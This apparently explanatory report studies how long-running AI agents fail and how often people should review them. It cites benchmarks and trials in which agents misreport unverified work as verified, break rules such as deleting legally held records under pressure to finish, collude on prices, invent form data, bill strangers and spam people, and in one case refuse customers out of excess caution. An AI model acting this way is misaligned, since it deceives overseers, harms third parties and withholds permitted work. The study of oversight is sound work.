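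The agents usually had the evidence they needed to correct themselves. In 41 runs, they received it but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but not the belief that had caused the problem, so it came back in another form.

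This also explains why restarts often fail. In 56 runs, the error was in the plan, the task instructions or the rule for when to stop, so an agent restored to its earlier state would have repeated it. In the other four, false information had spread to places that restoring one agent would not affect.

The annotation is a weak point because people did not systematically check the AI model's records. An independent comparison gives some reassurance. In the 88 runs where people had already labelled the decisive mistake, the model's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. In 37 runs the model chose an earlier step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. In 11 it chose a later one, and the researchers checked those by hand. The systems are also old by the standards of late 2026, and worked on questions and programming tasks in closed environments.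 None of the 95 runs affected an outside system, so the study can't show how often agents leave behind damage like the renamed account.

The 18% figure is evidence that agents can continue for a long time after a failure has become likely. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs with a similar pattern, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. The figure does not show that the early part of a run is the riskiest, because the position of an error depends partly on how long the agent continues afterwards. In the renamed-account run, the mistakes came about 17% of the way through, but they would have come about 63% of the way through if the agent had given up after ten turns of waiting.

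Some failures came from the software around the agents. A text search of one set of 58 failed runs, done without the AI annotator, found that 26 ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the runs blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25. An operator who reads only final answers could make the same mistake and try to correct an agent that was not at fault.

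### Errors that look like finished work

A newer test suggests that current agents also make errors that leave no obvious sign. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Guy (2026) gave agents 507 business workflows in areas such as retail, car insurance and IT support, then checked the company's final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. Many failed attempts ended without an error after the agent had made individually valid changes, so a supervisor watching for error messages would have missed these failures.

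Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of workflows on a single attempt and 47.5% of workflows on all 20 attempts. If every attempt had the same 66.5% chance of success, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 3 workflows in 10,000. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular workflows. On the workflows it did not complete every time, its average success rate works out to about 36%. The open model Kimi K3 was less consistent, completing 57.4% of workflows on a single attempt and 17.6% on all 20.

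When a persistent agent handles the same kinds of request every day, work it has done correctly 20 times will probably go well again. But if it mishandles one type of refund, it will probably keep mishandling it. Its activity log will look normal, so someone has to check the customer's account to find the error.

How much harm an error does then depends on how long it takes to notice. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on July 18 and that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. The company notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the submission, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The single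 tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, but an agent that made the same mistake once a week would have sent another 11 before anyone told the police.

A simple model shows how detection time affects the build-up. Suppose the supplier-email agent saves one false belief a month, such as a wrong bank account, and each belief causes one wrong payment a month until someone finds it. The table shows the number of false beliefs in the agent's memory, which equals the number of wrong payments it makes each month.

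| Age of the agent | Each belief found after 1 month | Each belief found after 3 months | Beliefs never found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 months | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| 24 months | 1 | 3 | 24 |

The agent makes new errors at the same rate in every column. If reviewers find each false belief within a fixed time, the harm per month levels off, and a long-running agent is no more dangerous than a new one. If they never find the false beliefs, the harm per month keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

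The human work also levels off if reviewers check only what the agent saved each month, but they will miss bank account details that were correct in March and out of date by June. To find these, they have to go back through old entries, and that work grows with the size of the memory unless someone deletes what the agent no longer needs.

### Simulated businesses that run for a year

Agents used to go off track in long simulations even without bad instructions or old data. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine business. The individual decisions were easy, but each run used more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long loops of irrelevant activity, from which it rarely recovered. The failures were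 not clearly linked to when the model's context window (the text it can consider at once) filled up.

The best models no longer show this decline. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and has it run a vending machine for a simulated year, with suppliers that may cheat it and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a consistent rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. Some of the improvement may come from the test's note and reminder tools, which are better than those in the original version.

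This is the best evidence against the idea that agents inevitably get worse the longer they run, but a profitable agent can still behave badly. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version in which models manage rival machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that the models began to coordinate prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A supervisor who watched only profits would have missed both the price-fixing and the broken deal.

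Models did much worse when the market kept changing. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) gave each model $1 million to run a simulated software company for 500 days. Competitors improved their products, customers' preferences shifted, and the effects of a bad decision often appeared much later, as customers cancelled or the company's reputation fell. Most models went bankrupt. Even counting only each model's best run, just Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than $1 million. No model beat a simple program that followed fixed rules. All of these models now have stronger successors.

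The models also behaved differently as the simulation went on. Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early, then became more passive once it had built up some cash. It attracted more customers than Fable 5 at first but had lost them all partway through the run. An operator could easily miss this change, because a company with a large cash reserve can look healthy for a while after its customers have gone.

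### Live trials with real money

Real businesses have been harder for agents than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models started 15 small online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours from November 30. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742.

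In the trial, GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times across its five businesses, or about once for every 18 hours that a business was open. It was so cautious about a rule on delivery times that it turned away customers it could have served. Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the others passed to a human. But it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. An operator who judged each agent's need for supervision by how often it asked for help would have thought Neon needed the least.

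Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes worse behaviour in a 72-hour trial. Seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it, then billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately but could not recall the emails.

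Almost every agent in that trial was idle most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. The trial therefore recorded far fewer hours of work than its length suggests.

Trials this short can't show whether an agent gets better or worse over months, and longer ones are harder to interpret because the operators step in. In May 2026, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported favourably on a Stockholm café that an agent had run for two weeks. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* later put the café's losses under Gemini at $6,000 before GPT took over. Both accounts may be right, since a café can have strong sales and still lose money. But someone who reviewed only the sales at two weeks would have had little reason to look more closely.

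### Goal drift and pressure to finish

An agent can also pursue something different from what its operator asked for. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes this as "quietly drifting from the goal". Researchers have studied this much less than how to make agents complete longer tasks. The survey's first search found 1,419 relevant papers, of which only 10 were mainly about why long runs fail, how reliable they are, or how to oversee them. A second search specifically for such work added 128 papers, so the count of 10 partly reflects the first search's terms.

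Goal drift is hard to measure because a change in behaviour can be a sensible response to new information. When Claude Opus 4.8 became passive in the software-company simulation, it may have drifted from its goal of building a profitable business. But the simulation scored models on their final cash, so spending less may have seemed a good strategy. Measuring profits and completed tasks can't show which explanation is right. An operator could test for drift by giving a long-running agent and a fresh copy the same decisions, then asking a reviewer whose choices better fit the original instructions. If the long-running agent's choices are different but better, it has learned something useful.

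Agents can also do harm by sticking to a goal too firmly. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Korean company NAVER, tested agents on three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a written rule. The first required deleting records under a legal hold to get a set of records below a size limit. The second required releasing software that the release manager had not approved, and the third required sharing the details of customers whom the privacy policy protected. The agent could always stop and report the problem instead.

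The researchers then told the agent not to stop until the task was done, and whenever it tried to stop early, they told it to keep going, up to six times. Lee and colleagues call this "persistence", but it has nothing to do with memory or how long an agent has existed. This pressure raised the share of runs in which agents broke a rule from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. For the one commercial model, the share rose from zero to 27.1%.

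A user who took part in the run could undo most of this effect. The table shows the results for the three open models.

| Pressure to finish | User | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 38.9% |
| Yes | None | 68.8% |
| Yes | Tells the agent to carry on and expresses trust | 65.3% |
| Yes | Asks the agent to justify its last action | 41.7% |

Both kinds of user replied at the same points in the run, so the time they spent might look similar. The trusting user made little difference, while the questioning user brought violations back to about the level seen without the pressure. Both users were scripts, and the questioning one approved the agent's work whatever it answered, so the improvement came from making the agent answer and required no expert judgement. A person who read the answers and rejected bad ones might do better.

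Lee and colleagues also tried telling the agent to keep notes on what it based each decision on. With no user present, this instruction lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4% in the three models they tested. With a questioning user, the rate was 25.0%. The instruction had no effect on one of the models, even though that model wrote the notes every time.

These rates come from tasks that the researchers deliberately made impossible, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary work. The study also did not test whether violations become more common the longer an agent runs. But an agent that runs for months is more likely to encounter a task that it can't complete within the rules, and operators often tell long-running agents to keep going without asking for help.

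### Learning from corrections

Memory can also reduce the supervision an agent needs. An agent without memory would need the same instructions every run, but if the supplier-email agent saves and applies corrections, its operator should only have to tell it once that a certain supplier bills in euros. The most common problems then disappear first, and the supervisor has less to explain each month.

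Guy's results make this plausible. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on about 241 of the 507 workflows, so a supervisor could concentrate on the rest. One lasting correction to a workflow that usually fails would prevent many future errors. In the year-long vending simulation, models with notes and reminders also kept a simple business going without human help.

Neither test measured how much agents learn from being corrected. In the Villanova study, agents often had the right information and failed to use it, so a correction stored in memory may not change what an agent does. An operator can test this by giving an agent the same kinds of work in its first and sixth months and counting the corrections it needs each time. Reviewers should check the work equally closely in both months, since the number of corrections would also fall if they checked less closely.

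### When a reset helps

Resetting an agent on a schedule limits how long a false belief can last, even if nobody finds it. Resets may also reduce new errors. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, a fresh start from a correct intermediate value lowered the model's error rate. But in the Villanova study, restoring the agent's earlier state would have fixed only 35 of 95 failures. Zhao supplied a value known to be correct, whereas a restored agent would often have kept the faulty plan or instructions. A reset probably works best when a person checks what the agent restarts with.

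A reset also erases useful corrections. Suppose again that the supplier-email agent saves one false belief a month, and that each belief goes unnoticed and causes one wrong payment a month until the next reset. Each wrong payment takes three hours to fix. After a reset, someone needs six hours to reteach the agent what it lost.

| Time between resets | Fixing payments, hours per month | Re-teaching, hours per month | Total |
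|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 2 months | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 months | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 months | 18 | 0.5 | 18.5 |

The second column is based on the average number of false beliefs in memory, which is half the number of months between resets. The best interval is the square root of 2R/(b × h), where R is the hours of re-teaching, b is the number of false beliefs saved per month, and h is the hours of repair per false belief per month. Here it is two months. With resets at a fixed interval, the human work per month depends on that interval and no longer on how many years the agent has been running.

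An operator can reduce re-teaching by keeping a list of corrections that a person has checked and loading it after each reset. If re-teaching then takes one hour, monthly resets take 2.5 hours of human work a month in total. Someone needs to recheck the list from time to time because corrections can go out of date.

A reset can also create new errors outside the agent. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. Before resetting the supplier-email agent, the operator should compare the agent's list of unpaid invoices with the bank's record of payments.

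## Choosing when a person should check

Reviewing a running agent more often takes more human time but gives errors less time to do harm. Choosing how often to reset an agent involves the same kind of trade-off.

### The square-root rule

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and nobody notices a failure until the next review. Each review takes c hours of human time and catches every failure. Each hour between a failure and its discovery adds ℓ hours of human work, such as cleanup.

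If reviews are τ hours apart, they take c/τ hours of human time per agent-hour. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two reviews, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. Undetected failures therefore cost λℓτ/2 per agent-hour, and the total is

cost per agent-hour = c/τ + λℓτ/2

A longer interval lowers the cost of reviews and raises the cost of undetected failures. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives

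τ = √(2c/(λℓ))

For example, suppose a review takes 10 minutes, the agent fails once every 16 hours, and each hour that a failure goes undetected adds an hour of human work. The best interval between reviews is then 2.3 hours. For each hour the agent runs, reviews take 4.3 minutes of human time and undetected failures add another 4.3 minutes.

| Change to the example | Best interval | Review time per agent-hour |
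|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.3 hours | 4.3 min |
| The agent fails a quarter as often | 4.6 hours | 2.2 min |
| Undetected failures cost ten times as much | 44 minutes | 13.7 min |
| Each review takes 20 minutes | 3.3 hours | 6.1 min |

If the agent fails a quarter as often, an operator who wants to minimize the sum of review time and losses would cut review time only by half. An operator who only needs to keep losses at the old level of 4.3 minutes per agent-hour could wait 9.2 hours between reviews, which would cut review time to a quarter, or 1.1 minutes per agent-hour.

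The formula does not include the agent's lifetime. A ten-hour run and a thousand-hour run both need 4.3 minutes of review per agent-hour, although the total rises from 43 minutes to 72 hours. Very short runs need more review per hour if a person checks all finished work, because even a one-hour run needs a 10-minute review at the end. The review time per agent-hour therefore falls as run length increases up to 2.3 hours, then levels off.

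The failure rate is hard to measure, but the rule works fairly well even when the estimate is far off. If an operator estimates the failure rate at a quarter of its true value, the reviews will be twice as far apart as they should be, and the total cost will be 25% above the minimum.

### Computer checkpoints and hidden failures

The formula comes from Young's 1974 paper *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, which worked out how often a computer should save its progress. Saving takes time, but a computer that crashes has to redo everything since the last save. In Young's example, an IBM machine failed about once every 14.7 hours and took 15 seconds to save, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

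Young assumed that the operator notices a crash immediately, so the computer loses half an interval of work on average. But agents often fail without visible signs. If a reviewer finds an error and can't tell when it began, the agent may have to redo everything since the last review, which doubles the average loss. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) applies this case to AI agents, and the factor of 2 disappears from the formula, leaving √(c/(λℓ)). In the example, the best interval falls from 2.3 hours to 1.6, and the review time rises to 6.1 minutes per agent-hour.

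The square-root rule is an approximation that works when failures are rare compared with reviews. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, tested it in simulations of a computer that took five minutes to save. The rule worked well when the computer failed once every 24 hours, but not at all when it failed every 15 minutes. An agent that fails that often probably needs fixing before anyone works out its review schedule.

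Inspection theory deals with a closer match to silent agent errors, namely equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives the examples of standby generators and stored missiles, which may have stopped working long before anyone needs them. The chapter derives an exact condition for the best interval:

e^(λτ) − (1 + λτ) = λc/ℓ

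For the agent that fails every 16 hours, the exact interval is 2.26 hours, only 2% shorter than the square-root rule gives. Both calculations assume that inspections never miss a failure. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the harder problem in which inspections sometimes miss one.

### The time it takes to read the work

The review in the example takes 10 minutes however much the agent has done. Part of a real review also takes a fixed amount of time, because the reviewer has to stop other work and remember what the agent is doing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of when agents should ask for clarification, also counts the time the agent spends waiting for an answer and the trust it loses by interrupting too often as drawbacks of asking.

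The rest of the review time depends on how much new work there is to read. If the reviewer needs r hours to read an hour of the agent's work, the cost becomes

cost per agent-hour = c/τ + r + λℓτ/2

The best interval stays the same, because the reviewer eventually reads all the work whatever the interval. But the oversight rate can't fall below r. If reading takes 3 minutes per agent-hour, the agent in the example needs 7.3 minutes of review per hour. If it fails a quarter as often, it needs 5.2 minutes, a drop of less than a third. Even with one review a day, it would need 3.4 minutes per hour.

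Faster agents raise this minimum. If a new version does twice as much work per hour, reading that work takes 6 minutes per agent-hour, even if it contains no more mistakes per task. An operator can lower the minimum only by having people read less of the work, for example by sampling it or relying on summaries, and people may then miss more errors.

The minimum oversight rate stays constant over a run only if the reviewer can ignore work that someone has already checked. Suppose the reviewer rereads everything from the start every two hours, at 3 minutes per hour of work. In an eight-hour run, the reviewer reads 2, 4, 6 and then 8 hours of work, which takes 60 minutes, or 7.5 minutes per agent-hour. In a 40-hour run, the same habit takes 21 hours, or 31.5 minutes per agent-hour. The oversight rate grows with the length of the run even though the agent is no less reliable.

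### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a more detailed model from watching people use agents. They gave eight people five tasks each, such as booking travel and editing an image. In most of the tasks, people saw the result only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. They usually responded to errors in the same four stages:

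1. **Confirm.** The user looks at the result and decides whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose.** If it is wrong, the user goes back through the steps to find the first mistake.
3. **Correct.** The user tells the agent how to fix the mistake.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

All 40 attempts reached the first stage, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five attempts, people failed to identify an error. In three of those, they saw that the result was wrong but assumed the agent would fix its early mistake later.

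The model calculates the expected time to finish a task correctly. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will check again after step j. The expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T*(m − 1)]

Here T*(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if the user makes all later checks at the best points. The sum covers every step m between i and j where the first error could occur. Diagnosis covers steps i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The program works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next check from each step. Correction time doesn't affect the schedule, because the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

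In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, confirming took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 seconds, and redoing a step took 10 seconds. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and a single check at the end when it got 99% right.

The square-root rule gives a similar answer for reliable agents. An error in a stretch of n steps takes about 13n/2 seconds to find and fix on average, because the user inspects roughly half the steps and the agent redoes the other half. The best spacing between checks is then about 4 steps for an agent that gets 91% of steps right, and 12 steps for one that gets 99% right. With a spacing of 12, there is little reason to check a 16-step task before the end. At the same accuracy, a 1,000-step task would need about 80 checks, still about 12 steps apart.

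Many deployed agents take too few steps between human interventions for the exact schedule of checks to matter much. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

#### The study with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents. The agents filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person supervised two versions of each task, one with checks along the way and one with a single check at the end. Both versions contained an error at the same point.

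The extra checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 265 seconds to 229. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference. The benefit depended heavily on where the error was.

| Position of the error | Effect of extra checks on completion time |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% shorter |
| Middle | about 2% shorter |
| Late | 4.5% longer |

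If a person finds an early error only at the end, the agent has to redo almost the whole task. If the error comes late, the agent has little to redo, and earlier checks only take up time. The extra checks would also have wasted time in runs with no errors, which this comparison did not include.

On average, people spent 78% of the completion time waiting for the agent, 13% on confirmation and 9% on diagnosis. Extra checks increased the total time people spent on confirmation, and much of the overall saving came from the agent having less to redo. Someone who does other work while the agent runs would therefore save less time, and might even spend more time supervising. Each confirmation took 38% less time, though, because people had to consider only the latest steps.

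The tasks took about four minutes each, and the schedule assumed agents would finish only about a third of them without an error. The study is therefore good evidence that intermediate checks help people supervise unreliable agents on short tasks. It did not test how people check an agent that runs for days and rarely fails.

### Early reviews and longer gaps

Zhou and colleagues' model sets both the number and timing of checks. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, asked where to place a fixed number of reviews when a person knows what they want but hasn't fully explained it to the agent. In their model, the agent produces a piece of work in T stages, such as the paragraphs of an article, and the person can review it K times. At each review, the agent revises everything it has written so far.

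Luo and Ding choose the review stages s₁ to s_K to minimise

J = expected error in the final work + c(s₁) + … + c(s_K)

Here c(s) is the cost of a review at stage s, and the expected error is the sum over all stages of the squared distance between what the agent delivers and what the person wanted. The result depends on five assumptions:

- What the person wants at later stages does not depend on the drafts the agent has written since the last review.
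- The agent's expected error at a stage depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review.
- A review reduces the error in the latest stretch of work to a fixed fraction κ of what it was.
- The error grows with the number of stages since the last review.
- A later review costs more than an earlier one, because there is more to read.

If reviews cost nothing, the gaps between them should differ by at most one stage. Under all five assumptions, the gaps should never get shorter as the work goes on, according to Luo and Ding's main theorem. This theorem, called the nonuniformity principle, covers the stretches of work that end in a review but not the work after the last review.

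An example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the reviews are at stages 5 and 8, so the agent works for five stages and then for three. Swapping the two stretches moves the first review to stage 3 and leaves the second at stage 8. The total error stays the same, because it depends only on the length of each stretch, but the person has a shorter draft to read at the first review. The same swap improves any schedule in which a longer stretch comes before a shorter one.

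According to a second theorem, all K reviews should come in the first K stages if each stage of delay adds more to the cost of a review than it could save in errors.

#### A worked schedule

Luo and Ding also give a method for finding the best schedule. It assumes the cost of a review is proportional to the length of the draft, and each unreviewed stage adds the same amount to the agent's expected error. The user has to choose κ and η, where η is the cost of reading one stage divided by the error each unreviewed stage adds.

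In an example with ten stages, three reviews, κ = 0.5 and η = 0.6, the method starts with one stage before each review, which leaves seven to place. It adds them one at a time wherever the extra cost is lowest. Adding a stage to a stretch of length d that ends in a review costs 0.5 × (d + 1), plus 0.6 for every review it delays. Adding one after the last review costs d + 1. The table shows these costs, with the lowest in bold.

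| Stage to place | Before review 1 | Between reviews 1 and 2 | Between reviews 2 and 3 | After review 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | **1.0** |
| 5th | 2.8 | 2.2 | **1.6** | 2.0 |
| 6th | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | **2.0** |
| 7th | 2.8 | 2.2 | **2.1** | 3.0 |
| 8th | 2.8 | **2.2** | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 9th | 2.8 | 2.7 | **2.6** | 3.0 |
| 10th | 2.8 | **2.7** | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Final length | 1 stage | 3 stages | 4 stages | 2 stages |

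The reviews therefore come at stages 1, 4 and 8. If η were above 6, they would come at stages 1, 2 and 3.

In this example, the exact positions of the reviews matter less than the theorem might suggest, as long as they are not all left until the end. By the same formula, this schedule has a total cost of 19.3. Nearly even reviews at stages 2, 5 and 8 raise the total by 1%, to 19.5, while leaving all three until stages 7, 8 and 9 raises it by 58%, to 30.4.

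#### Two experiments without people

Luo and Ding tested five review schedules, and no review, in two experiments. An agent wrote the "related work" section of 40 scientific papers in one and built 10 web pages in the other. Language models took the person's place in both, and the same model that reviewed the drafts also graded the final work from 1 to 10. They measured how much the reviewer had to read by the total length of the drafts in the writing experiment and by the sum of the stage numbers in the web-page experiment. The quality scores are averages with standard errors.

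| Reviews at stages | Writing: reading cost | Writing: quality | Web pages: reading cost | Web pages: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 511 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 6 | 6.21 ± 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 819 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 10 | 7.74 ± 0.21 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 1,122 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 14 | 7.04 ± 0.23 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1,180 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 15 | 7.56 ± 0.20 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1,797 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 24 | 6.58 ± 0.26 |

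Every schedule with three reviews did much better than having no reviews. In the writing experiment, the five schedules with reviews scored within 0.2 points of each other, too close to tell apart. For the web pages, reviews at stages 1, 3 and 6 scored over a point higher than reviews at stages 7, 8 and 9, but their lead over the nearly even schedule was within the margin of error. The schedule with the fastest-growing gaps, with reviews at stages 1, 4 and 9, scored lower than the nearly even one.

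The main argument for early reviews is therefore that they take less reading. This assumes the reviewer reads the whole draft each time, which is sensible for an article or a web page, where a new paragraph can make an old one redundant. But someone supervising an agent that handles separate support tickets can read just the new ones, and the gaps between reviews should then be about equal.

### When reviews should get closer together

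Luo and Ding assume that the agent's errors build up in the same way after every review. If the hazard rate rises during a run, later reviews should come closer together. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a version of the square-root rule for a changing hazard rate. The gap at time t is

gap = √(2c/(h(t) × ℓ))

where h(t) is the hazard rate at that time. The table applies this to the three agents from the earlier comparison of hazard rates, each of which has a 50% chance of getting through 16 hours of work. Reviews again take 10 minutes, and each undetected hour costs an hour.

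| Shape k | Time of first review | Gap around hour 16 | Gap around hour 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (falling hazard) | 2.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1.3 (rising hazard) | 3.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.0 hours |

For the agent with the rising hazard rate, hour 64 is more than four times as risky as hour 1, but the gap between reviews falls by less than half. An operator who doesn't know whether the hazard rate is rising or falling can reasonably start with equal gaps, since the best gaps for these agents are all between two and about four hours. The formula is a good approximation. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) compared a schedule of this type with the exact optimum in an example with a rising hazard rate, and the schedule's expected cost was less than 0.5% higher.

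Growing stakes have the same effect as a rising hazard rate. If the supplier-email agent handles four times as many payments in June as in January, an undetected error could do four times as much harm per hour, and the gap between reviews should halve. But if each review also takes four times as long because there is more to check, the best gap stays the same. Reviews should become more frequent only if the expected harm grows faster than the time each review takes.

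In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best schedule put more checks in the middle of a task when four steps there were less reliable than the rest. When later steps took longer to confirm, it spaced the checks further apart towards the end.

#### Adjusting to how a run is going

A fixed schedule also does not adjust to what the reviewer has already seen. *Cadence* (2026) tested coding agents that received guidance from an AI monitor every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. Runs that were going badly solved 23.87% of their problems with guidance every 3 steps and 14.19% with guidance every 15. Runs that were going well solved at least 88.28% at every interval. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses an AI reviewer that checks again sooner when a run looks uncertain and waits longer when it looks stable.

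The same logic applies to human reviews, although both systems use software to check the work and a person can't return every three steps. In the earlier example of an agent with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, a clean review after four hours lowered the chance of failure in the next hour from 27.5% to 8%. By the square-root rule, the gap before the next review could then be almost twice as long as at the original failure rate. If a review finds a serious error, the person has reason to come back sooner, at least until they know what caused it.

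An agent can also ask for help between reviews. Pu and colleagues removed two important pieces of information from the instructions for tasks that require many software tools. Five models solved 36% to 44% of these tasks within three attempts. When the models could question a simulated user, their success rates rose by 27 to 42 percentage points, though GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models asked too few. Questions can replace some early reviews, but only where the agent notices that something is missing. An agent may also wrongly believe it has already asked, as the one that renamed itself "Alex Turner" did with its colleague.

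#### Checks before irreversible actions

The square-root rule assumes that harm builds up gradually until someone finds the error, so it does not fit an action that does all its harm at once, such as sending a large payment or deleting a database. Someone who reviews the run an hour later may find the mistake but can't prevent it. A final review can also be misleading. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that some runs scored as solved had included irreversible, destructive actions.

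*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checks where the evidence shows that a person can still change the outcome. For an irreversible action, that means just before it happens. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require such checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

A reviewer can calculate when an extra check is worth the time. Suppose the reviewer approved the supplier-email agent's work an hour ago, and the agent is about to send a batch of payments. If the agent fails once every 16 hours, there is about a 6% chance that something has gone wrong since the review. A 10-minute check is worthwhile if it would prevent a mistake that would take more than 10 ÷ 0.06 minutes, or a little under three hours, to fix. Many wrong payments would take longer than that.

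These checks are in addition to the regular reviews, and the time they take depends on how often the agent does something irreversible. Checking one batch of payments a day takes a person 10 minutes a day, whether the agent has been running for a week or a year. If the operator lets the agent send payments every hour, the checks take 10 minutes an hour, more than twice as much time as the regular reviews in the original example.

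## Measuring what a human checker catches

The square-root rule assumes that every review catches every failure. Real reviewers miss things, so an operator who schedules enough minutes may still get too little oversight. Suppose a reviewer has a chance d of catching a failure, and the same chance again at the next review if they miss it. An average failure then goes unnoticed for τ(1/d − 1/2) hours instead of τ/2, and the best interval between reviews becomes

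τ = √(c/(λℓ(1/d − 1/2)))

The table applies this to the earlier example of 10-minute reviews and an agent that fails once every 16 hours.

| Detection rate | Best interval | Review time per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 hours | 4.3 min |
| 80% | 1.9 hours | 5.3 min |
| 50% | 1.3 hours | 7.5 min |

More frequent reviews make up for a low detection rate only if each review has an independent chance of catching a given error. A reviewer who doesn't know that a billing program should subtract refunds will probably miss that omission at every review.

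### People checking a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's hidden mistakes. Thirty-six people, mostly intermediate programmers, each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one with a hidden defect that passed them. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

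People found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In the easiest task, the agent's program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the bug, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

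The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects in different ways. Almost everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 attempts it was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own program without saying what to look for. In five attempts, people had evidence of the defect on their screen but misread it.

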